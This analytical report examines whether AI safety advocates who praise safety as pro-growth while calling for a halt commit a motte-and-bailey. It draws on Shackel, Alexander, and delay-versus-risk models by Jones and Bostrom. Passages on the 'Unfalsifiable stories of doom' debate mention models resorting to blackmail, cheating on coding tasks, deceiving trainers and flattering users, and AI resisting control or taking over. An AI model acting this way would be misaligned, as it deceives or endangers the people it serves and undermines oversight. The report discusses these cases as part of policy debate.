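# The motte-and-bailey charge against pro-growth arguments for AI safety

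## What the charge says and how to test it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Its advocates range from engineers who test commercial chatbots to campaigners who expect some future system to wipe out humanity. Many say that safety measures help technology progress, because people adopt a machine sooner when they trust it. Some have also signed letters calling for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Critics have accused the advocates of using the pro-growth message as cover for the call to halt. They call this a "motte and bailey", after a type of medieval castle, because someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards.

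As an argument, the charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI safety advocates say that safety measures help technology to progress.
2. The same advocates want a halt to advanced AI development, or predict that it will end in human extinction.
3. Nobody can mean both of these things.
4. Therefore the talk of progress is a front for the wish to halt.

The motte is the claim that safety helps progress, and the bailey is the demand for a halt. Anyone can check whether advocates have said both by reading what they published, but the same person must have made both claims, since one advocate may have praised safety rules while another called for the halt. It is harder to tell whether a person can sincerely hold both. Even if nobody can, the charge does not yet follow, because either claim could be the pretence. The charge assumes that the demand for a halt is the sincere one, but a researcher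 might sincerely want ordinary safety rules and sign an alarming letter only to get a hearing.

The motte is easy to defend. In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, mocked Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The pro-growth argument is that industries thrive partly because of such regulation, which is a stronger claim than Kahn's, but neither claim comes close to calling for a ban.

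An accelerationist believes that faster AI development is good and that most proposals to slow it do harm, though several of the critics below would reject the label. The Civitas Institute describes accelerationists as people who want even highly capable models in use quickly so that the benefits spread, and contrasts them with "doomers", who demand extensive testing before release. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* uses the same word for people who fear that AI will drive humanity to extinction. A critic who uses "doomer" loosely can therefore merge the call for testing (the motte) with the fear of extinction (the bailey), even if no advocate has switched between them.

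A pause is a halt to some kind of AI development for a set time or until a stated condition is met. A moratorium is a halt that governments impose, or that developers agree on among themselves, usually with no fixed end date. The open letter of March 2023 used both words. The magazine Reason (2023) quoted its request that all laboratories pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and that governments "step in and institute a moratorium" if they did not. An indefinite pause has no predictable end date but does not necessarily last forever, as *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out.

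### What the critics have said

Accelerationists seldom state the whole argument. Leading the Future, for example, is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums for election campaigning. Technology executives and investors back it, and it held $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, after passing $20 million to two affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). When it launched in August 2025, its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, warned of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" (Fortune, 2025). They attributed an aim to their opponents but did not accuse them of disguising it.

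Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, has opposed AI pauses in print since they became a serious proposal. In *On Pausing AI*, Thierer (2023) treated the March 2023 letter as part of a "technopanic" and quoted with approval a Bloomberg editorial saying that a pause "seems likely to evolve into a more generalized opposition to progress". The editors granted that a brief and partial moratorium might do little harm in itself, but they worried about what it would become. That worry could be correct even if every signatory were honest, because whether a halt would end is a question about institutions and politics, separate from what its supporters privately want.

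In a longer work, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) came closer to alleging a motive. They wrote that fear appeals and inflated threats are meant to frighten the public and policymakers into "extreme steps to curb or halt technological progress", though they acknowledged that many critics of AI had argued levelheadedly. Most of their examples are people who state the bailey in print. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for an end to all large training runs and for airstrikes on data centres that break the ban. Michael Cuenco, an editor at *American Affairs*, wanted an indefinite AI ban under rules that politicians would find hard to loosen. The examples support the premise that some advocates want a halt, but they do little to show that anyone has concealed that aim, since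 these people published their demands in magazines.

Palladium's article goes further than any of these by describing several factions that "seek to cripple" AI through "weaponized regulation", which treats regulation as a means to another end. But the fullest version of the pattern comes from the Internet Governance Project, a research group that follows technology policy. According to its *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), most "doomers" have retreated from saying that AI will kill us all to saying that it will eliminate all jobs, yet on 4 June 2026 Anthropic revived the call for a pause with the same underlying concern. This account includes both a retreat and a return, but it attributes the retreat to a loose group and the return to a single company. The group's fallback position is also, in the article's words, "equally extreme", so it is not a motte.

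### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the motte-and-bailey image in 2005. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, he compared how postmodernist writers argue about truth and knowledge to the defence of a castle. The motte is a dark, damp stone tower on a mound, built only to hold the bailey, the pleasant land around it. A ditch protects the bailey from a few attackers. When many come, the owner withdraws into the tower until they give up, then returns to his land. The bailey stands for a position that its proponent wants but can defend only lightly, and the motte for one that he can defend but does not want.

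The simplest case is what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, an ambiguous sentence that is trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on the other. One of his examples is "Morality is socially constructed." It sounds like the claim that right and wrong are whatever a society makes them, but when challenged, its defenders fall back on the claim that people get their beliefs about right and wrong partly from their society.

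By 2014 many people were calling the manoeuvre a fallacy. Shackel objected on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that a fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions. Nor does the shift from bailey to motte always depend on giving one word two meanings. The doctrine does make fallacies easy to commit. The crudest is "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which someone offers the reasons for the modest claim as if they were reasons for the bold one. To show that someone has committed a fallacy, a critic needs a single argument by that person. But a doctrine has adherents, and Shackel holds that a critic may fairly reproach those who advance the bailey while relying on others to defend the motte.

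Most people know the idea from a blog post of the same year, *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Alexander, 2014), which describes it as a sequence of moves in a conversation. In one example, a seller of quack medicine tells patients that his remedy cures cancer. A sceptic asks for evidence. The seller answers that sick people need hope and that even a placebo can relieve stress, which the sceptic can hardly deny. After the sceptic leaves, the seller tells the next patient that the remedy cures cancer. He has given no evidence for that claim, but the exchange has left the impression that he met the objection.

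The trick depends on the seller promising cures again after the sceptic's visit. If he had stopped, he would have conceded the point, and if he had come back with a successful clinical trial, he would have defended his claim.

Alexander also described a mirror-image abuse, "weak-manning". A weak-manner refutes a real but unrepresentative member of the other side, the one with the worst argument, and claims to have refuted everyone on that side. Two people who know both terms can trade accusations indefinitely, with one complaining that the other keeps retreating to an easy claim, and the other complaining of having to answer for the most extreme person in the movement. Alexander advised dropping the labels and naming the exact proposition in dispute.

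### Where the label fits badly

Alexander's post gives an example close to AI. People who predict a "singularity" may define it as a time when technology has become unimaginably strange, which few would dispute, and then use the word for a specific scenario in which machine intelligence explodes. This fits the motte-and-bailey pattern because the same word is used for both claims. "Safety helps progress" and "halt superintelligence" have no such word in common. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A person who wants nobody to build it may have been thinking of medical software or customer-service chatbots when praising safety rules, so the two claims may be about different kinds of system.

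That difference does not fully clear the advocates, because Shackel's later account allows a doctrine to contain very different propositions, as long as they are linked in some way. The label would apply to an advocate who, when asked to justify a ban on superintelligence, talked about aircraft certification and acted as if that were enough to justify the ban.

Shackel's motte is also a position that nobody wants to hold. But many people in AI safety spend their careers on model testing and incident reporting and want those things for their own sake. Anyone who brings the charge against such a person has to show that the modest claim isn't the position they really want to hold.

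The motte-and-bailey charge also differs from similar accusations in the order of events it describes. Critics of AI safety campaigns mostly use other terms. The policy analyst Dean Ball called a 2025 statement on superintelligence a "prelude" to something more radical, US Vice President J.D. Vance has used "Trojan horse", and some safety advocates have accused their own side of a "bait-and-switch". In all three, something harmless comes first and something harmful follows. In a motte-and-bailey, the arguer starts with the ambitious claim (the bailey) and retreats to the easily defended one (the motte) only when challenged. A critic who calls a statement a prelude is partly making a forecast and needs evidence of the later demand, while a critic who alleges a motte-and-bailey needs evidence that a retreat has already happened.

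The phrase entered the argument over AI campaigns from the safety side. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* is a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who thinks that AI endangers the world but that critics have a point. The post takes as its example the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. That claim is limited to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. A reader might accept it and still fear that it prepares the way for a vast regulatory apparatus that stifles technology without solving the problem. The writer proposes that anyone who makes a simple statement also say plainly what else they want. In the writer's view, MIRI has mostly done this, even saying that states should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres, but other groups have not always done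 so.

### One speaker or many

The same post quotes an older one that named a slower process, hedge drift. A careful author attaches caveats to a claim, but journalists, allies and even fellow scientists drop them as they repeat it. The claim can become much stronger than the original without anyone lying. The older post added that an author who knows how this happens can deliberately stay in the motte while others spread the bailey, which is harder to detect than one person switching between the two. It even argued that authors who foresee the drift and do nothing come close to intellectual dishonesty, because they could easily prevent the harm.

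Opponents also drop caveats, which makes the bailey look larger than it is. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause training systems above a stated level, but about two weeks later Thierer described it as calling for a pause on the "deployment and research" of giant AI systems. Yudkowsky had written that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to stop large training runs. Thierer summarized him as wanting governments to be open to using nuclear weapons.

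Even without drift, a movement can seem to switch between claims when no individual member does. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* attributes many cases of the pattern to the number of people arguing at once. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes three groups. Members of group A always make a sensible claim, members of group B always make a crazy one, and members of group C make the crazy claim and retreat to the sensible one when challenged. A critic who has met group C is right to accuse its members, but an honest member of group A who faces the same accusation can't prove their honesty, because every sensible statement they make looks to the critic like more of the motte. The critic may end up with a belief that no evidence could change.

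One reader of that post replied that the label is fair only when the same person shifts between claims, within one work or across several meant to agree. This contradicts Shackel, who would let a critic fault a doctrine's adherents collectively. Shackel's rule works where people declare that they hold a definite set of beliefs, but AI safety has no agreed set. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* made a similar objection to talk of a single doomer movement. Other readers of the post about the three groups suggested a compromise, which is to ask the moderate to say publicly that the extreme claim is wrong. A moderate who rejects it only in private, or who gains a good deal from leaving it unchallenged, deserves some suspicion, because people do divide roles this way on purpose, as in "good cop, bad cop".

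### Contradiction and concealment

Two claims contradict each other when they cannot both be true. A speaker conceals one of the claims when they keep it from an audience that would care about it. Contradiction and concealment can each occur without the other, as the invented campaigners in this table show.

| | The campaigner tells the audience both claims | The campaigner hides one claim from the audience |
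|---|---|---|
| **The claims can both be true** | She tells senators that testing today's models will help hospitals to adopt them, and that nobody should build superintelligence until someone can control it. | She tells senators only about the hospitals, and raises money elsewhere for a ban on superintelligence. |
| **The claims cannot both be true** | He says in one speech that companies should release every model at once and that they should release none for ten years. | He tells investors that AI training needs no limits, and tells his supporters that all of it must stop. |

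The charge places advocates in the bottom right-hand cell. Proving that they contradict themselves places them only in the bottom row, because confused people can contradict themselves in good faith. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), for example, accuses many big players in AI governance of confusion without questioning their sincerity. It contrasts two views, that the world must act together to slow AI down and that the United States must outrun China, and remarks that many of these players want to believe both.

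The top right-hand cell matters more than its place in the dispute would suggest, because it contains dishonesty that no test for contradiction will catch. A commenter on *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* defended "some mild motte-and-bailey" as a way to hold a broad coalition together. The commenter suggested that a campaigner on television should pair the statement that many admired people oppose building superintelligence with the statement that it might kill everyone, and should not usually spend time explaining that some of those people reject the second statement. The commenter did object to falsely saying that they all agree. But even without that claim, and although the two statements are compatible, the viewer comes away with the false belief that all of those people accept the second.

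### Four tests

This report uses four questions to separate the parts of the charge and compare the cases that follow. Nobody in the dispute has agreed to these questions.

- Speaker: does one person or body hold both claims?
- Retreat: does the speaker offer the mild claim when someone attacks the strong one?
- Consistency: can both claims be true?
- Disclosure: did the same audience hear both?

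Under the Speaker test, an organisation's official statements count as one speaker's, and signing a letter counts as agreeing with its text, but not with everything the other signatories believe. If different people made the two claims, the charge against any one of them fails unless there is evidence that they deliberately divided the claims between them.

The motte-and-bailey charge depends on showing a retreat. The evidence has to come from an actual exchange in which a critic attacks the halt, the defender replies by citing the benefits of safety, and the defender later returns to the halt with no new argument. Two quotations from different years are not enough, because the speaker may have changed their mind.

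The Consistency test depends on the exact wording of both claims, including which systems each covers and for how long. In a headline, "AI" may mean any program that learns from data or a machine that nobody has built yet. A critic who reads both claims as broadly as possible will almost always find a contradiction, but it will almost always disappear if a sympathetic reader takes both as narrowly as possible.

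Disclosure bears most directly on the word "front". The test is whether decision-makers, such as legislators weighing a bill, could easily have learned of the stronger aim from the speaker's own public statements. An advocate can fail this test even after passing the one for consistency, but doesn't have to state every belief in every speech to pass it.

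## How one view of risk can favour both speed and a halt

An advocate passes the Consistency test if one set of beliefs can support both praising progress and calling for a halt. The conditional view can support both, because on this view the right speed depends on how dangerous a particular system is and how much a delay would reduce the danger. Someone who holds it might want every hospital to have diagnostic software this year and nobody to build superintelligence for the next twenty years.

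### The break-even cost of a delay

Suppose a developer can build an AI system now or after a delay. Let p₀ be the chance that it causes a catastrophe if the developer builds it now, and p₁ the chance if the developer waits. Let c be the share of the system's benefits that the delay costs, for instance because patients die before a new drug reaches them. Count the full benefits as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Building now is then worth 1 − p₀ on average. Waiting gives a 1 − p₁ chance of a good outcome, but only 1 − c of the benefits remain by then, so it is worth (1 − p₁)(1 − c). Waiting is better when

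(1 − p₁)(1 − c) > 1 − p₀

and solving for c gives the highest cost worth paying:

c = (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

The numerator is the risk that the delay removes. The denominator is the chance that things go well after the delay, because the lost benefits count only if the catastrophe is avoided.

The table applies this to two imaginary systems. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Frontier system | Narrow tool |
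|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if built now (p₀) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe after the delay (p₁) | 5% | 0.05% |
| Share of benefits the delay costs (c) | 2% | 2% |
| Value of building now | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| Value of waiting | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Highest cost worth paying | 5.3% | 0.05% |
| Better choice | Wait | Build |

The delay halves the risk in both columns and loses the same share of the benefits. But halving a 10% risk removes 5 percentage points, while halving a 0.1% risk removes only 0.05. If a delay always halves the risk and loses 2% of the benefits, waiting becomes better than building once the starting risk exceeds about 3.9%. So two people who agree about everything except whether a model carries a 2% or a 6% risk will disagree about whether to pause it.

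The calculation counts only the loss of the system's benefits in a catastrophe, but human extinction would also destroy everything people already have. If what they have is worth nine times as much as the system's benefits, the largest loss from delay worth accepting rises tenfold, to about 53% for the frontier system and 0.5% for the narrow tool. At that ratio the tool's developer should still build, but at about 39 times even they should wait, and the true ratio for a minor product is surely higher. Anyone who promises fast progress with narrow tools therefore has to believe that the tools' risk of causing extinction is close to zero, well below the 0.1% in the table.

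### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built the best-known economic model of the choice. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. He begins with a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone.

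Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% annual risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and growth of 10% more than makes up for it. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, which is more than growth adds, so society should shut the AI down at once. In the version of the model most favourable to AI, the 1% case justifies using it for forty years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", but the sharp change between them doesn't depend on which is right. People with the same values could want opposite policies because their risk estimates differ by one percentage point.

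Jones's second model drops the yearly risk. Society either adopts the AI and faces a single immediate chance of extinction, or never uses it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for different values of γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they are. When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing cannot rise above a certain level, however much people consume.

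| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people whose wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth would not justify a 10% risk of extinction. Longer lives would justify much more risk than money does, because people would be risking life to gain more of it. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy to 200 years, which would make an extinction risk of more than one in four acceptable.

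Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and AI that would bring infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people care about. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. An appeal to future generations therefore doesn't show which policy an advocate favours.

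Jones's adopt-or-never choice is a special case of the break-even formula. A system that nobody ever builds carries no risk, so p₁ is zero and the largest loss worth accepting is p₀. A permanent ban is right when the risk exceeds the share of future welfare people would give up by never having the technology. When γ is 2 and growth is 10%, that share is 4.9%.

Jones's models mostly leave out temporary delay. He notes at the end that safety research might lower the risk, that waiting for it could be the best choice, and that his calculations would apply once the risk could fall no further. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to cover pauses. An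 August 2025 update to that post reported an error in the code behind the pause results. With the corrected code, some pause was best in cases where the search had previously stopped too early.

### Moving fast and then pausing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much more impatient conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Even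 if success added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 33%.

In terms of the break-even formula, Bostrom thinks that never building superintelligence would deprive living people of 97% of what they could have had, while Jones's comparable figure was 4.9%. Someone who put the risk at 20% would support a permanent ban if they used Jones's figure and oppose it if they used Bostrom's, even if their beliefs about how AI works stayed the same. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may be about what a longer life is worth and whether people not yet born count.

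When Bostrom allows for waiting, he assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. If the work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a system with a 5% risk should launch at once, one with a 20% risk should wait about eight months, and one with a 50% risk should wait more than nine years. If the work halves the risk every year, the waits at 20% and 50% become 2.6 and 3.9 years. Waits are longest for systems that start out very dangerous and improve slowly, but very slow progress usually favours an early launch because waiting then reduces the risk so little.

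An earlier and simpler model, from Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighs the risk from launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. According to Bostrom, the model implies that the best time to launch is when the proportional improvement in safety falls to the level of those other dangers. This rule applies the break-even formula to one very short delay after another, until waiting another day is no longer worthwhile.

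Such a rule implies a release condition, which must be met before a halt ends. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives figures for a version in which people are mildly averse to risk, care somewhat less about later years and expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, people who start at a risk of 50%, 80% or 99% wait for different lengths of time, but all launch when it falls to about 21%. If the work halves the risk each year, they wait until it falls to about 4%. Few campaigners would accept a 21% chance of universal death, but the figure shows that someone can favour a halt of many years and still know what would end it.

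Speed and restraint combine most directly in a version where researchers learn faster once they have an actual AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Bostrom leaves loosely defined). Bostrom supposes that between AGI's creation and its full release, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. In one scenario, the initial risk is 20%, AGI would arrive in five years, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Someone who can't change the arrival date should wait about nine months after AGI arrives before releasing it. Someone who could also bring that date forward should build AGI as fast as possible and then hold it back for over a year, launching 1.3 years from the start, which is just long enough to use both periods of rapid learning.

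Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favours both speed and a halt, which critics call a contradiction, but his view offers little support to people who want to halt frontier training today. In his scenarios, learning about safety is slow at present, so a pause now would improve safety less than the same pause later.

The paper drew fierce criticism from people worried about AI. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and read Bostrom as mostly supporting it. An online reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he sees the interests of living people as only one part of ethics and was working out what follows from that part.

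The charge can also be made against arguments for speed. Another reader accused the paper of inviting a motte-and-bailey, in which people would slide between a technically correct calculation that assumes away most of the moral and practical problems and a vague sense that acceleration is good. Bostrom replied that this was plausible.

### Keeping the option to stop

Nobody knows p₀, though supporters of a pause often treat it as known. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare for a halt without yet demanding one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls such preparation "building the brakes". He defines "capability restraint" as the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. He argues that anyone who accepts that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing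 down, yet opposes all restraint, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

A variation on the earlier table shows why someone who wants speed can still benefit from being able to delay some systems. Suppose that half of all frontier systems carry a 0.1% risk and half a 19.9% risk, which keeps the average at 10%. As before, a delay halves the risk and loses 2% of the benefits. Building every system at once is worth 0.900, and delaying every system is worth 0.931. If a test could tell the two kinds apart, developers could build the safe ones immediately and delay only the dangerous ones, which would be worth 0.941. This would be safer than building everything at once, and half the systems would arrive sooner than under a general pause.

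Real tests would be less accurate. Bostrom modelled weak ones, in which a system with a 20% risk fails the test only one time in five. In one of his scenarios, testing moved the average launch from 6.3 years after AGI became available to 4.2, but slightly raised the average risk. In another, it delayed the launch from 1.5 years to 3.0 and cut the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. People were better off on average in both. This supports the pro-growth safety framing, but only where developers would otherwise have waited out of ignorance. A test doesn't speed up companies that would have released the system anyway.

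People can also take slowing AI seriously before deciding whether to support it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* took no firm position on whether anyone should try to slow some AI research. Its writer thought that the first guess should be a strong "probably" and that people in AI safety had been dismissing the idea without much thought. An advocate who says this to one audience and praises new medicines to another is uncertain about AI and enthusiastic about medicine.

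Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the blockchain Ethereum, has argued for both speed and a possible halt. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, interviewed him about his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin agreed with accelerationists that most technologies leave people better off and that delaying them can do people terrible harm. But he thought that some technologies are exceptions and that AGI is unusually likely to be one. He also shared the accelerationists' fear of giving governments control of technology.

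Buterin's answer was to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. In a follow-up essay, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) described this programme, d/acc, as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". According to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive, the essay makes two proposals for AI safety. One would make people who use, deploy or build AI legally liable for harm. The other is a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism in industrial-scale hardware, which would allow a temporary cut in computing power.

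The two parts of d/acc can support each other. A pause is more valuable if people use the time to strengthen their defences, because the risk then falls further before development resumes. Buterin also put both parts in the same published essay, so a reader drawn in by the acceleration would also come across the pause.

### Where the defence fails

The conditional view protects an advocate from the charge of contradiction only if the advocate's own numbers support both recommendations. If a delay leaves the risk unchanged, then p₁ equals p₀ and the largest loss worth accepting for the delay is zero. In Bostrom's basic timing model, a system with a 95% chance of killing everyone should launch at once if safety work makes no progress, because living people would otherwise die of something else. This result is extreme because the model counts only the living, but the same conclusion follows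 from the formula whenever waiting causes any loss without reducing the risk and the system will be built eventually. An advocate of a six-month pause therefore needs to explain what researchers would do in that time.

A delay can also raise the risk. If p₀ is 10% and the halt would raise it to 12%, the break-even cost is below zero, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it brought some other benefit. Bostrom lists many ways a halt could raise the risk. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security might shift it from civilian laboratories to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trained large models, so the first systems after the pause would be far more capable than any that society had adapted to.

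Carlsmith, who favours restraint in principle, shares several of these worries and adds that international controls could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian regimes. He thinks computing power gives efforts at restraint significant leverage, because frontier AI needs a great deal of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain. Algorithms are much harder to police. As they improve, any hardware that escapes the controls becomes more dangerous, which limits how long a halt could keep reducing the risk.

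The defence fails differently when someone thinks the risk is close to 100%. Suppose p₀ is 99% and a year's delay would lower it to 98%. That doubles the chance of survival, so the delay is worth half of all the benefits. The same reasoning may then justify another year, and another after that. Bostrom's figures for a 99% starting risk include a wait of 35 years if safety work removes 1% of the risk annually. If people care less about later years, the wait becomes 97 years, or 825 if the work removes only 0.1% of the risk annually.

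Someone who accepts such figures can consistently call for a halt. But they can't also honestly tell people alive today that the halt is a step towards the abundance superintelligence would bring, because they don't believe any condition for lifting it could be met in those people's lifetimes. They can still honestly promise growth from other technologies, so it is important for a campaign to say which systems it would stop. Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The pair suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition. Technically this gives the ban an end, but it is too remote to support a promise that people alive today will see growth from superintelligence.

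Even an achievable condition needs someone with the power to declare that developers have met it. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be harder to arrange between countries, because joint safety evaluations might require them to share algorithms and other secrets. Campaigners could ask for red-lighting now and leave the questions about green-lighting for later. But Carlsmith warns that those questions might become urgent quite quickly if the world can't hold a complete halt for long.

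The form of the halt also matters. Bostrom is relatively friendly to a pause in which a leading company gives up part of its head start, since the pause ends once a rival catches up. A tightly enforced international ban has no such limit. He also describes how a delay could become endless without anyone intending it, as when a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The calculation assumes that development resumes, but whether governments do lift such halts is a historical question.

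### Can anyone check the probabilities?

Everything above depends on p₀ and p₁, and critics say that nobody can know either. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest case against the risk estimates in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, and they write that the company's critics tell them their work will destroy the world. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Barnett and his co-authors regard as the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom.

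Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with current methods to have alien preferences and to kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett and his co-writers ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about today's systems, not for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. By November 2025, when they wrote, millions of people were using AI every day in situations its training had never covered, and in their view it rarely if ever seemed to be plotting against anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to appear friendly. Barnett and his co-writers compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with either kindness or a plot, but they consider a plot implausible without specific evidence of malice.

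Yudkowsky and Soares offered examples of bad behaviour, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail and cheating are human vices and are not evidence of alien motives. They also rejected the book's comparison between training an AI and biological evolution. They argued that evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. In their view, this should make the results of training easier to predict.

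The critics' argument about iteration bears on p₁ as well as p₀. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would succeed. The critics expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but could not take over the world, just as Microsoft can't easily be switched off but can't conquer anyone. Developers would use this period to find and fix faults, as they did with cars and aircraft. If safety comes mainly from releasing systems and repairing them, a delay before release removes little risk, and the case for waiting fails even if the starting risk is substantial.

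One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that predictions about future systems may have to rest on logic, because some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who train it, might appear only in a very capable AI. When researchers do produce such behaviour in today's models, the reader added, people dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour is possible. Another reader thought alien motives were irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfishness would be dangerous too. This is a good answer to the point about human vices, but it doesn't answer the argument about iteration, which would apply equally to selfish and alien machines.

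The demand for testable estimates also applies to people who want to go faster, because saying that the risk is too small to justify a delay is a claim about the same unbuilt systems. Barnett and his co-writers would answer that a catastrophe is the extraordinary claim and needs stronger evidence. They do accept that AI poses specific risks, and think the most plausible are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users or cheating on tasks.

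Jones's second model avoids part of the problem by working out how large the risk would have to be to change the decision, instead of estimating the risk itself. With γ at 2 and growth at 10%, the threshold is about 5%, so people don't need to know whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 40%, because either is too high. Judging whether the risk is above or below 5% is still hard, and the choice of model matters even more. The thresholds in Jones's and Bostrom's work range from under 2% to over 97%, so anyone can find a respectable calculation to support the policy they already want.

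The conditional view is coherent, but an advocate can make almost any pair of recommendations consistent by choosing suitable probabilities afterwards. Their claim to hold the view is more credible if they state in advance their estimates and what they would expect to see if those estimates were wrong. Barnett and his co-writers say that Yudkowsky and Soares have instead declared each new development compatible with what they always believed. Whether or not that is fair to them, if an advocate did this, no test result would lower their estimate of the risk, so a release condition based on evidence of safety could never be met.

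## Earlier halts: recombinant DNA and nuclear power

An advocate who promises growth after a pause is predicting that the pause will end. Two technologies of the 1970s seem to offer conflicting evidence about that prediction. Molecular biologists voluntarily suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, resumed work the next year and had an approved medicine by 1982. In the same decade, American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors, and regulators approved no new construction between 1978 and 2012.

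### Seven months without certain experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reported that researchers had already given bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance. Researchers had also spliced frog DNA into a ring of bacterial DNA that then multiplied inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

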